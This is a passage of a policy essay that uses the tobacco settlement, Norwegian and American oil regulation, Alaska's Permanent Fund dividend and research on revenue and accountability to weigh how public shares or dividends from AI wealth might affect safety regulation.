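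Britain and Norway also regulate differently from the United States. American inspectors mainly checked whether operators followed detailed rules. In the North Sea, a company has to show the regulator that it has identified the dangers of its operation and can manage them. The National Commission wanted the United States to adopt this approach for high-risk wells. Better rules, stronger unions or more inspectors per rig could each explain much of the gap in deaths, and none of them depends on how a country collects its oil revenue.

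Catastrophes are also too rare to settle the matter. Less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the record of American drilling looked good enough for Obama to say that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". If the Gullfaks C incident had been slightly worse, Norway might have had its own inquiry into an overly trusting regulator and a state that owned most of the operator.

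Norway put its safety regulator under a different minister, while the United States gave its safety bureau a new name and a director but left it under the official who was also responsible for leasing. A later secretary could undo the American change with a four-page order. The same problem could arise under the AI proposals. Even if the commission that voted the public's AI shares were wholly separate from the agency that tests AI models, both could still answer to a president who wanted the shares to rise.

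## The tobacco settlement and states that depend on cigarette sales

Ordinary use of cigarettes causes harm, without any accident like an oil spill, so a government that collects money on each pack profits from sales that will later make some of its citizens ill. American states have long collected such money through cigarette taxes. In November 1998, 46 of them also settled their lawsuits against the four largest cigarette companies (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) in return for yearly payments with no end date. By April 2026, these states, the District of Columbia and five territories had received $176 billion, according to *Payments to States since Inception through April 21 2026* (2026), a table from the National Association of Attorneys General.

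The states had sued mainly to recover what they spent on treating smokers. Under the *Master Settlement Agreement*, which R.J. Reynolds publishes in full, they gave up all civil claims over the companies' past conduct. For future conduct, they gave up only monetary claims arising from the use of ordinary tobacco products, such as claims for the cost of treating people who start smoking today. A state can still prosecute crimes or ask a court to stop a company from breaking the law. Residents also kept their own right to sue (Public Health Law Center, *The Master Settlement Agreement*, 2019).

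The 1998 settlement reversed the states' financial interest in future smoking. Before it, a state that paid for a smoker's cancer treatment could try to recover the money from the tobacco company. Now the state bears that cost itself and receives a payment that rises with cigarette sales.

### What a fall in sales costs a state

The companies' base payment has been $9 billion a year since 2018. An inflation adjustment raises it by at least 3% every year. A volume adjustment then lowers it if the original companies ship fewer cigarettes than the 475.7 billion they shipped in 1997. The percentage reduction is 98% of the percentage fall in shipments, so a 50% fall reduces the payment by 49%. A final deduction of about 11% accounts for Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas, which had settled separately.

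The table applies these rules to the payment due in April 2026. NAAG's *Calculation of Inflation Adjustment Under MSA Exhibit C* (2026) gives the inflation figure, and its *MSAI Shipments and Total Market 1999 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 shipments of 109.9 billion cigarettes.

| Step | Amount left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Base payment | $9.0 |
| Add 144.4% for inflation | $22.0 |
| Subtract 75.4%, because shipments were 76.9% below 1997 | $5.4 |
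| Subtract 11.07% for the four states that settled separately | $4.8 |

The states actually received $5.07 billion, which includes money from smaller companies that joined the settlement later.

At these rates, the states lose about 81 cents for each pack the original companies don't sell. A 10% fall in those companies' sales would cost the states about $440 million a year. California gets roughly 13% of the money, so it would lose about $58 million. In January 1999 North Dakota's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, confirmed to a state legislator that the money would disappear if virtually everyone quit smoking (North Dakota Legislature, 1999).

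Inflation has hidden much of the loss. Shipments fell by 9.4% in 2025, but California's payment fell by only 5.6%, from $725 million to $685 million. The states received $6.0 billion in 2000 and $5.1 billion in 2026, although the original companies' shipments had fallen by nearly three quarters. A state can manage a slow decline if it plans for one. Colorado's Legislative Council Staff, for example, expected the state's payment to shrink from $77 million in 2025 to $65 million in 2028.

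The settlement contains a small windfall clause. If the original companies' operating profit from cigarettes rises above its 1996 level, adjusted for inflation, they give back part of the reduction in their payments for lower sales volume, up to about a quarter of the extra profit. This gives the states some interest in higher cigarette prices as well as higher sales.

The 81 cents is tiny beside the cost of smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, a yearly report from a group of health charities, puts smoking-related health care at more than $241 billion a year and says taxpayers cover over 60% of it. The taxpayers' share comes to about $18 for each pack Americans bought in 2025. A state that counted all these costs would prefer to lose the sale. But it would lose the 81 cents the following April, while the health savings would take much longer to arrive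 because today's medical bills come from decades of past smoking. Much of any saving would also go to the federal government, which runs Medicare and shares the cost of Medicaid.

### The Illinois bond

In March 2003 an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ruled in *Price v. Philip Morris* that the company had misled smokers about the health risks of "light" cigarettes, and ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. A company that appeals such a judgment normally has to post a bond to guarantee payment if the appeal fails. Byron set the bond at $12 billion to cover the award and interest.

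Philip Morris also owed the states about $2.6 billion, due April 15. On March 27 its general counsel, Denis Keane, wrote to the states' attorneys general that it was "presently uncertain" whether the company could make the payment, according to KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments*.

Thirty-seven attorneys general filed a brief asking Byron to set a bond that would "avoid any adverse effect on payments to the states", as the Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced. The brief also asked for the bond to be large enough to protect Illinois consumers. The attorneys general threatened to sue Philip Morris if it missed the payment, so they were not simply taking its side. But many of them had sued it for deceiving smokers only a few years earlier, and they were now asking a court to demand less security from it.

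Oklahoma's attorney general, Drew Edmondson, openly asked the court to consider the "fiscal problems of sister states" and said many had already budgeted for the settlement payment (Southeast Missourian's *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit*). The smokers and the states had become rival creditors, and the states were better placed to be heard. The victims and the windfall distributor of a bankrupt AI developer would be rivals in the same way.

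It is unclear whether Philip Morris lacked the cash. Jeffrey Harris, an MIT economist who testified for the smokers, said the company could raise its prices to pay for the bond (Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris May Not Have to Post a $12-Billion Bond*). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called the letter an attempt to "bully and blackmail the states" and said the company should first cut its marketing, dividends and share buybacks. On April 14 Byron reduced the bond to $6.8 billion, and Philip Morris announced it would pay the states on time (Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond*).

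An appeals court then ruled that Byron had to follow the normal rule, and in August he restored the $12 billion bond. The Illinois Supreme Court reinstated the lower figure in September, as KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond* describes. In 2005 that court threw out the verdict, so the smokers never needed the bond.

Money alone doesn't explain who signed the brief. California stood to lose $330.7 million, more than any other state (Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*), yet neither its attorney general nor New York's signed. There was also a respectable reason to want a lower bond, since a bankruptcy could have delayed payment to the smokers too. Still, 37 attorneys general took Philip Morris's side on the question that mattered most to it that month. O'Keefe and colleagues list this relief from political risk among the benefits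 of signing a windfall clause.

### Caps on appeal bonds

Several legislatures made such help permanent. In 2003 Florida limited the bonds that companies in the settlement must post to appeal to $100 million, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Appeal Bond Reform*. If a company lost another $10.1 billion case, it could appeal in Florida after securing about 1% of the award. The Missouri General Assembly (2003) capped these bonds to "secure and protect the monies" from the settlement. New Jersey's law, *Section 52:4D-13* (2003), refers to "the uninterrupted flow of tobacco settlement revenues".

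Most states now limit appeal bonds in some way, but *Price* did not cause all of these laws. Louisiana tied a $150 million cap to the settlement in 2001, before *Price*. Some later caps, such as Hawaii's in 2006, cover defendants of every kind, and business groups had their own reasons to want them. The Missouri and New Jersey laws are the best evidence that the payments influenced legislators, because the payments are the stated reason for both.

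An appeal bond stops a defendant from paying out its cash to shareholders during a long appeal and having too little left to pay the plaintiffs if they win. New Jersey's legislature said its cap on these bonds would not change what a company owes if it loses. That is true on paper, but a cap moves the risk of nonpayment from the company to the people it harmed. Opponents of one Florida bill argued that cheaper appeals would also encourage companies to delay until plaintiffs ran out of money or died.

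### Protecting the payers from competitors

The companies in the settlement feared that rivals that had not signed would undercut them, so the agreement lets them pay less if they lose market share because of it. Once their combined share has fallen more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, each further point takes 3% off their payment, until the loss reaches about 17 points. A total loss of seven points, for example, would cut the payment by 15%.

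A state can escape the cut by passing a law that removes the outsiders' cost advantage and enforcing it diligently. Few legislatures would risk not doing so, because each exempt state's share of the cut falls on the states that aren't exempt. If the national cut were $750 million and Colorado were the only state that had failed to enforce its law, it could lose its whole payment of about $74 million.

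The model law requires a company outside the settlement either to join it or to put a similar amount into escrow. According to a summary by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the escrow money can be used only to pay judgments or settlements against that company, which gets back whatever is left after 25 years. This is a sensible answer to the judgment-proof problem, since a small cigarette maker might otherwise sell for a few years and close before its customers fell ill. It also stops untaxed newcomers from making smoking cheaper. But while states were making small companies set money aside for future judgments, they were reducing the security that the largest companies had to provide for actual ones.

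The companies also gained influence over how well states enforced these laws. They disputed payments year after year and held back part of the money until arbitrators ruled. The first arbitration, over the payment due in 2004, did not end until 2013. The arbitrators found that six states had not enforced their laws diligently enough in 2003, according to notes by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. New York settled its disputes in 2015 and received about $701 million of withheld money.

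The protection was incomplete. The original companies' share of American cigarette sales fell from 93% in 1999 to 69% in 2025, though part of what they lost went to smaller companies that had joined the settlement.

### Selling the payments to investors

Many governments raised money early by selling bonds to be repaid from future yearly settlement payments. The market for these bonds grew to $80 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026). The New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke* lists how 13 states and the District of Columbia used the proceeds. Ten of the 14 spent at least some of the money on budget relief.

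In theory, a state that has sold all its settlement payments should care less about cigarette sales, because investors bear the loss when people quit. Bondholders did bear the loss in Nassau County, New York. The county's bond-issuing company received $14.7 million in April 2026 and owed $44.2 million in June, according to Tobacco Reporter's *New York*. It missed the principal payment, which was the tobacco bond market's first default.

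But governments often kept a stake. New York City was entitled to whatever remained after its bondholders had been paid, and the original contract held back part of this money after certain events, such as smoking falling more sharply than forecast or the market share of companies outside the settlement rising above 7%. In 2003 those companies passed 7%, and a rating agency downgraded R.J. Reynolds, which was another such event. The city expected to lose between $54 million and $67 million a year until it restructured the debt. In 2024 it agreed to back the bonds with its remaining settlement income to prevent a default, and so took back part of the risk it had sold.

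States depended most on tobacco settlement money just before they sold bonds backed by it. *State Tobacco Dependence*, a press article reposted by Reclaim Democracy, reports that when Philip Morris sent its letter in 2003, California was about to sell $2 billion of tobacco bonds to help cover its deficit, and New York was planning a $4.2 billion issue backed partly by tobacco money. Doubt about one April payment threatened to cost these states many years' worth of income at once.

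The sales were also expensive. ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt* reports that forecasters had assumed smoking would decline at roughly half the actual rate, and that some bonds promised as much as 76 times the amount borrowed. Governments that spent the proceeds immediately have little left from the settlement to spend on today's smokers.

### Smoking kept falling

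Smoking kept declining even though states depended on cigarette sales. Americans bought 439 billion cigarettes in 1999 and 157 billion in 2025, and fewer than 10% of adults now smoke. Before the settlement, sales were already falling by about 2% a year from their 1981 peak of 640 billion. They fell by about 3% a year from 1999 to 2021 and have fallen much faster since then, as smokers quit or switched to vaping.

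The settlement probably helped reduce smoking. A company that owes 81 cents more for each pack it sells has a reason to raise its prices, and higher prices discourage smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimates that a tax rise of $1.50 a pack in every state would lead 860,300 adults to quit within a year and prevent 231,600 children from becoming smokers. If the effect is roughly proportional, a rise of 81 cents would do about half as much.

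The agreement also ended most billboard advertising and the use of cartoons in marketing, which it defined to include Joe Camel. It closed the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, and required it to give New York's attorney general its internal papers, except those protected by legal privilege. Researchers and lawyers can now read millions of pages of industry documents in public archives. Because smokers kept their right to sue, they can still use these documents in court to hold the companies accountable.

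Taxes, indoor smoking bans and vaping also reduced cigarette sales, and no simple comparison separates their effects from the settlement's. But states adopted the taxes and bans even though these lowered the settlement payments they received, which is evidence against the crude view that depending on this revenue stops states from discouraging smoking.

But tax rises are a weak test, because they make money for the state. The campaign estimates that its proposed $1.50 tax rise would raise about $6.1 billion in the first year. If sales fell by 5%, the states would lose only about $220 million in settlement payments. Programmes that persuade people not to smoke are a harder test, because a state pays for them and then loses income if they work.

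### How much went to tobacco control

States spend little of their tobacco revenue on reducing tobacco use. In the 2026 fiscal year they will spend $728.6 million on prevention and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. That is 3.4% of the $21.7 billion they collect from tobacco taxes and the settlement together, or about 12% of the settlement money alone. It is also 22% of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends. Only Maine spends as much as the CDC recommends, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of the recommended amount.

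The agreement does not require states to spend the money on health. Connecticut received $105.5 million in 2025 and budgeted $1.5 million for tobacco prevention, while West Virginia received $50.4 million and budgeted $0.5 million. Nevada uses its payment for a health fund and college scholarships, according to *Attorney General Ford Announces $33.7 Million Payment from Ongoing Settlement* (2026).

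These figures don't prove that states neglect prevention to protect their revenue, since legislators underfund many programmes whose benefits arrive after the next election. But the figures weaken one argument in the Illinois brief, whose supporters said the payments funded health programmes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* cites data from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which had joined the brief, showing that only about 4% of the states' settlement money for fiscal 2003 went to tobacco prevention.

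### Changing the terms of the settlement

The states' reaction to the Illinois bond had little to do with the link between payments and sales, though that link looks like the settlement's obvious mistake. A fixed debt of $2.6 billion would have been in just as much danger, because the states feared that Philip Morris would run out of cash, not that its sales would fall. They were protective of the company because it would owe them money every year forever. If the companies could have raised the money for a single large payment in 1998, the states would have had much less reason to care whether Philip Morris survived.

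With fixed yearly payments, states would not have lost money when prevention reduced smoking. Fixed payments would also have removed the extra cost per pack that pushes prices up. A state could raise prices just as much with a tax, but its revenue would then depend on cigarette sales again.

The states' decision to give up claims for future medical costs is harder to defend. The companies now pay the states per cigarette, regardless of how harmful it is, so a company that made a less dangerous cigarette would owe the same amount. If the states had kept those claims, a company that sold a more harmful product would have risked owing more. The companies would surely have paid less for such a settlement, since much of what they were paying for was lasting protection from state lawsuits.

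Reserving money for prevention would have fixed the most visible failure. Just over half of the current payments from all the tobacco settlements would cover all the prevention spending the CDC recommends. But the prevention agencies would then lose income whenever they reduced cigarette sales, and when the attorneys general defended Philip Morris in 2003, they could have claimed much more credibly to be protecting public health.

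Louisiana and South Carolina partly avoided this dependence on cigarette sales by putting most of their bond proceeds into endowments. Like Norway's oil fund, an endowment can pay for public programmes from its investment income, which does not depend on how many people smoke.

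## Whether citizens who receive windfalls watch their governments less

In 2003, 37 attorneys general sided with Philip Morris over its appeal bond because the company was about to pay their states. Voters elect most state attorneys general and could have punished them for this at the next election. Whether voters do so may depend on where their government's money comes from and whether any of it reaches them.

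Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on rents a rentier state. Rents here are income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield, rather than from taxes on what people earn and buy. The argument that rents weaken accountability has two parts. First, a government with an oilfield needs its citizens less, whereas a ruler who depends on taxes has to keep people productive and willing to pay, and often has to give them a say in return. Second, citizens who pay little tax demand less of their government, because the money officials waste did not come from them.

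Either claim could be true without the other. For example, citizens might keep demanding honest government from rulers who no longer need their taxes. Experiments can test how citizens react to different kinds of revenue, but they can't easily test what rulers would do if they no longer needed tax revenue.

Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and concluded that natural resources do not cause authoritarian rule. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

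### The rent argument applied to AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could turn ordinary countries into rentier states. If AI does most work more cheaply than people, governments will collect their revenue from AI companies and gain little from educating citizens or keeping them healthy. Employers will also have less reason to treat workers well. Drago and Laine suggest watching the sources of state revenue for signs of this. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

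Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that, besides taxes, states need people to staff their security forces and run their legal systems. A government that could automate this work would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny, however its citizens felt about taxes.

The record of oil states is more mixed than the argument implies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people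 from a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones.

*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, leaves out this variation. It states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for at least Saudi Arabia and Oman. It advises passing the tax before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argued for signing windfall clauses early.

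A LessWrong reader objected that Norway and Congo, which the essays in *The Intelligence Curse* contrast, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The reader also doubted that AI would become able to do every job yet remain safe enough for a few companies and states to control. Others replied that people in a healthy democracy could vote for a share of the wealth. A pessimist could answer that democracy itself may depend on rulers needing many workers and soldiers. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, which would at least give people a forum that doesn't depend on their economic value.

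None of the current plans for sharing AI wealth would bring the United States close to Norway's dependence on oil. The Sanders fund would pay out about $350 billion a year, or roughly 7% of what the federal government now collects. A windfall clause would pay an independent distributor, so it need not add to a government's budget. The rent argument would be a serious objection to these plans only if wages shrank so much that taxes on workers raised little, and in that case the same problem would arise without them.

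Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and must pay citizens directly. The fund would keep people out of poverty for as long as the government kept paying, but it would protect them from the government only if it also made them willing and able to resist attempts to take the money away.

### Paying a tax in Indonesia

Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) tested whether paying tax makes people watch their government more closely. The experiment took place in Blora, a poor farming district of Java that expected large oil and gas revenues and already got most of its budget from the central government. Canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages during the three months before the 2010 election for district head.

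Each person first earned a small sum for taking part, about half a day's farm wage, and planned how to spend it. People in the windfall group received 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and kept it. The canvasser then set out another 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's income per person, explaining that 8,000 came from central transfers, natural resources and other windfalls. People in the tax group received 14,000 rupiah but had to hand back 4,000 as a pretend tax, which the canvasser added to 6,000 from other sources. Both groups therefore kept the same amount and saw a district budget of the same size.

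Paler also gave a randomly chosen half of each group real information about district spending, including that only about 30% of the budget went on programmes and services for citizens. The other half received unrelated facts about Blora. Everyone could then post a card telling the candidates either that they were satisfied with the district government or that they wanted it to do better. The mailbox was about ten minutes' walk away on average, so posting the card took some effort.

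| Response | Windfall group | Tax group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to learn more about how the district spends its budget | 76% | 81% | Yes |
| Agreed that people should pay more attention to the district government | 91% | 90% | No |
| Returned a postcard | 79% | 78% | No |
| Critical minus favourable postcards, among people without spending information | 71% | 77% | Yes |
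| Critical minus favourable postcards, among people with spending information | 78% | 75% | No |

The last two rows count people who returned no card as neither critical nor favourable.

Paying the tax made people somewhat more curious about the budget, and it made those who knew little about spending more critical. But it didn't make people more willing to act by contacting officials or joining a demonstration.

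Information raised interest in the budget more than the tax did, by seven or eight percentage points in both groups compared with five. It also raised the net share of critical cards in the windfall group from 71% to 78%, so people who had paid nothing became about as critical as taxpayers who had not seen the figures. Paler concluded that people in the windfall group cared just as much about misused money once they knew about it.

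Each payment from an AI dividend could come with a plain account of the past year's accidents and of any releases that regulators delayed or allowed. Recipients who would never look up this information might still react to it.

An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the taxpayers were giving back money they had received a few minutes earlier. Paler used the household budgeting exercise to make the money feel like their own, but a real tax on wages might provoke a stronger reaction. A lifetime of receiving dividends might also have effects that one visit can't reproduce. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, records that other researchers used Paler's data and code in 2022 to reproduce seven of the eight claims they checked. This shows that the calculations mostly hold up, but not that the experiment would have the same result elsewhere.

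### Taxes, oil and aid in Ghana and Uganda

De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018) did not find this effect in Ghana and Uganda. *On Revenues and Accountability* describes their parallel experiments on nationally representative samples of citizens. Each participant heard a short, truthful statement about money that would soon be available for public purposes. The amount stayed the same, but the researchers randomly varied whether it would come from taxes, oil or foreign aid. A fourth group heard about aid that would go to a non-governmental organisation instead of the government.

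Participants could then sign a petition against corruption, send a text message in support, and donate money to groups that campaign for good government. More than half signed and roughly half donated. People who had heard about taxes were no more likely to sign or donate than people who had heard about oil or aid to the government. The estimated differences were small and precise, so small samples don't explain the result.

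The researchers also questioned more than 500 members of parliament in the two countries, who likewise saw little difference between the three kinds of revenue. This bears only indirectly on the claim about rulers. If politicians thought taxpayers would watch them more closely, they should have expected tax money to do the public more good.

Who would spend the money mattered more. Citizens took more action when a non-governmental organisation would receive it, especially in Uganda, and they expected more benefit from it. They seem to have been more willing to act when they thought some good might result. For AI wealth, this would favour an independent distributor over a government fund, but citizens in a country with a more trusted government might feel differently.

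The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), gives two reasons for the result. Ghanaians and Ugandans pay much of their tax as value-added tax, which is hidden in shop prices, so they may not feel its cost. They also feel strongly that oil and aid money belongs to them. If so, people can care how public money is used even when it didn't come from their taxes.

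### Larger transfers in Brazil

Governments can behave worse after a windfall even if citizens care just as much. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) studies Brazilian municipalities, whose federal transfers jump at set population thresholds. A town with 10,189 people, for example, is entitled to a third more than a town in the same state with 10,188. Towns just above and just below a threshold should otherwise be much alike, so a difference in corruption between them probably comes from the money. IDP's *Constitutional Transfers from the Municipal Participation Fund* gives the sample as 1,202 municipalities.

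Larger transfers led to more observed corruption and to less educated candidates for mayor. Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters can't see exactly how much money the mayor has, so a mayor with a bigger budget can steal more and still provide the services voters expect. The chance to steal also attracts worse candidates, so a corrupt mayor faces weaker opponents. Todesco, in *More Transfers, More Corruption*, reports that in an earlier version of the study incumbents were also more likely to win re-election after a larger transfer.

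*The political resource curse*, a VoxEU column by Brollo and colleagues about their work, cites a study by Stephan Litschig that used the same population thresholds and found that extra transfers raised education spending and improved literacy. More money can increase both corruption and public services.

Brollo and colleagues compared larger windfalls with smaller ones, so they can't show that the same amount of tax revenue would have done less harm. The economist Lucie Gadenne later compared taxes with grants, also in Brazilian municipalities, and found that towns improved their schools' infrastructure when they collected more tax of their own, but not when they received larger grants. This is some of the best evidence for the rent argument, though a town that learns to collect taxes may also have become better run in other ways.

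### Why the results differ

The results of the Indonesian and African experiments differ less than their conclusions suggest. The African experiments measured petition signing and donations, which resemble posting a card, and the tax did not change how many people in Blora posted one. Paler found an effect on curiosity and on what people wrote, outcomes that the researchers in Ghana and Uganda measured differently or not at all.

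The taxes also differed. People in Blora gave up cash, whereas people in Ghana and Uganda only heard about taxes they would pay in future. Psychologists have found that people mind losing money they hold more than missing out on the same amount, so handing over cash may have mattered more than knowing where the budget came from. *Accountability and Taxation* fits this explanation, since taxation in that experiment increased the demand for accountability when it combined more than one feature of a real tax.

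The Brazilian study measured what officials did with the money, and citizens could be equally demanding everywhere and still fail to stop a mayor whose budget they can't see. Paler's finding about information supports this explanation and seems to be the more useful lesson for AI. Secrecy about what a developer or regulator knows may weaken accountability more than the source of the public's money does.

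These experiments gave the money to a government or a charity rather than paying citizens a regular share of the windfall, so any benefit to participants was indirect. A dividend gives people something of their own to lose, and Alaska has paid one for more than forty years.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and paid every eligible resident a first dividend of $1,000 in 1982. Alaskans therefore pay their state government little and receive money from it. If the rent argument is right, they should be poor at monitoring how it spends public money.

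Governor Jay Hammond hoped the dividend would make Alaskans guard the fund more closely. He expected politicians to raid a fund that nobody felt they owned, and thought a yearly cheque would give every household a reason to stop them. Like Paler's pretend tax, the dividend puts money into people's hands first, so that taking it away feels like a loss.

For a long time this worked much as Hammond had hoped. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to help balance its budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83% said no. Politicians then left most of the earnings alone until oil prices collapsed in the mid-2010s.

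But residents were guarding the dividend, which does not always protect the fund. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, cutting it to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto and ruled that the dividend must compete for money each year with the rest of the budget. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount. Two years later, he proposed taking roughly twice as much from the fund as state law allowed, largely to pay bigger dividends, but legislators refused. Hammond had meant public demand for the dividend to protect the fund, and Dunleavy was using that demand as a reason to spend the fund faster.

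### Whether the dividend turned Alaskans against public spending

The 1999 vote is the best evidence that the dividend made residents resist other uses of the money. It isn't conclusive, since voters may instead have distrusted the legislature or wanted it to cut waste first.

Since 2018 a single yearly withdrawal of about 5% of the fund's value has paid for both the dividend and public services. A larger dividend therefore leaves less money for schools and the police, unless the state finds other revenue. In 2019 Dunleavy vetoed more than $400 million of spending, including $130 million for the University of Alaska. Many residents protested and began a campaign to recall him, and he reversed part of the cuts.

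Alaskans defended public services as well as their dividends, but they have not brought back an income tax, which would help to pay for both. Safety regulators could similarly lose funding to a citizens' dividend if one AI fund paid for both. A separate budget for regulators would prevent this.

### Whether the dividend made Alaskans favour drilling

Most Alaskans support more drilling, but oil also provides many jobs and for decades paid for most of the state's budget. No study seems to have separated the dividend's effect on this support from the effects of jobs and state revenue.

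The dividend gives residents little reason to want a new oilfield. Suppose a field brought the state $1 billion in royalties in one year, and the constitutional minimum of $250 million went into the fund. At a 5% withdrawal rate, that would provide another $12.5 million a year. Even if the state spent all of it on dividends, each of roughly 600,000 recipients would get only about $21 more a year.

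The other $750 million would go into the state's budget. Before 2016, this money would have made little difference to the dividend, because the state calculated the dividend from the fund's average earnings over five years. Now that dividends and public services compete for money, extra oil revenue can allow a larger dividend. If legislators paid out the whole $750 million, each recipient would get $1,250. Something like this happened in 2022, when an unusually large payment followed a jump in oil prices.

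The original formula was therefore better at keeping people independent of the industry, because it tied the dividend to a worldwide portfolio built up over decades and left recipients little to gain from any new well. An AI fund that held only AI companies' shares would give citizens a much stronger financial interest in the release of new models.

Alaskans have not demanded as much as they could from oil companies. In 2020, about 58% of voters rejected a tax increase on the largest oil fields that could have allowed larger dividends. The industry had campaigned heavily against it, warning that investment and jobs would suffer. Wages probably mattered more to many voters than a possible increase in the dividend.

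The dividend evidently didn't stop Alaskans from holding a company to account after a disaster. The best test of their attitude to risk came in 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Prince William Sound after Alaskans had received seven dividends. Alaska and the federal government pursued Exxon, which agreed in 1991 to pay $900 million in a civil settlement. Residents of the affected area also gained a permanent citizens' council, which the industry must fund, to monitor the oil terminal and its tankers.

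It is hard to say whether Alaskans, who receive an annual dividend from the state's oil fund, watched their government closely enough. The dividend did not prevent corruption in the legislature. In 2007 two executives of VECO, an oil services company, pleaded guilty to bribing Alaskan legislators, partly to influence a vote on oil taxes. Federal investigators, not voters, had uncovered the scheme. Later that year the legislature raised oil taxes. People elsewhere who receive no dividend have been just as slow to notice corruption, so this case is weak evidence of the dividend's effect.

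### Offering money for a nuclear waste site

An offer of money can make people less willing to accept a known danger. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for radioactive waste, and they published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). Although most residents thought the site carried some risk, 50.8% said they would accept it. When the interviewers asked again and added that parliament would compensate every resident, support fell to 24.6%. In a second survey, of 206 people near other possible sites, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

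The offers started at more than $2,000 per person per year, and their size made no difference. When the interviewers raised the offer for residents who had refused, to as much as $8,700, only one changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call this crowding out. Many residents had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty, because the waste had to go somewhere, and an offer of money turned that duty into a deal they could refuse. People can also see such an offer as a bribe, or as a sign that the site is more dangerous than officials have admitted. The economists found little evidence that residents took it as a sign of danger.

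Researchers have seen the same effect in other settings. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found that parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A 1999 review of 128 experiments found strong evidence that rewards can weaken people's own motivation. Most of those experiments involved puzzles and similar tasks, which are very different from a decision about radioactive waste. An earlier survey in Nevada about the planned repository at Yucca Mountain found that offering residents thousands of dollars a year in tax rebates had no significant effect on their support, so compensation sometimes fails to increase acceptance without reducing it.

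Critics of crowding out argue that moral motives matter mainly when acting on them requires little sacrifice. People give up nothing by refusing a bribe in an interview, because the money isn't real. Later events in Wolfenschiessen support these critics. The company behind the repository promised the community millions of francs a year, and in 1994 a majority of its voters accepted the project. The wider canton of Nidwalden, which also had a say, rejected it in 1995.

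The local vote isn't a clean test either, because the company offered money to the community as a whole, which may feel less like a bribe than a personal payment, and residents had had another year to hear the arguments. But it does show that the survey did not reliably predict how people would respond to a real offer.

An AI dividend would usually differ from both Swiss offers because it would not require recipients to accept a particular danger in return. The money would arrive every year, and a safety rule might later reduce it. People could come to regard the dividend as theirs and resent the rule without feeling bribed. The Swiss survey is more relevant to a developer that offered a town shares in return for permission to build a data centre, or to Huang and Manning's idea of trading shares for approval of a driverless fleet. Such an offer could make people suspicious, which would help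 accountability if the danger was real.

### Whether an AI dividend would change support for regulation

No published survey experiment appears to have offered people an AI dividend and measured whether it changed their support for safety rules. The nearest is *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), the public registration of an experiment scheduled for June. The plan was to show participants different videos and different information about capital, then measure their views, including those on redistribution and AI regulation. The experiment seems to test how beliefs about AI, rather than payments, change people's politics. No results appear to be public yet.

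Other surveys cover either AI wealth or AI oversight. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about what they wanted from AI wealth. In an experiment in seven countries, people who compared possible AI policies generally preferred safety to innovation, and public oversight to self-regulation by companies, but they did not have to choose between safety and a payment.

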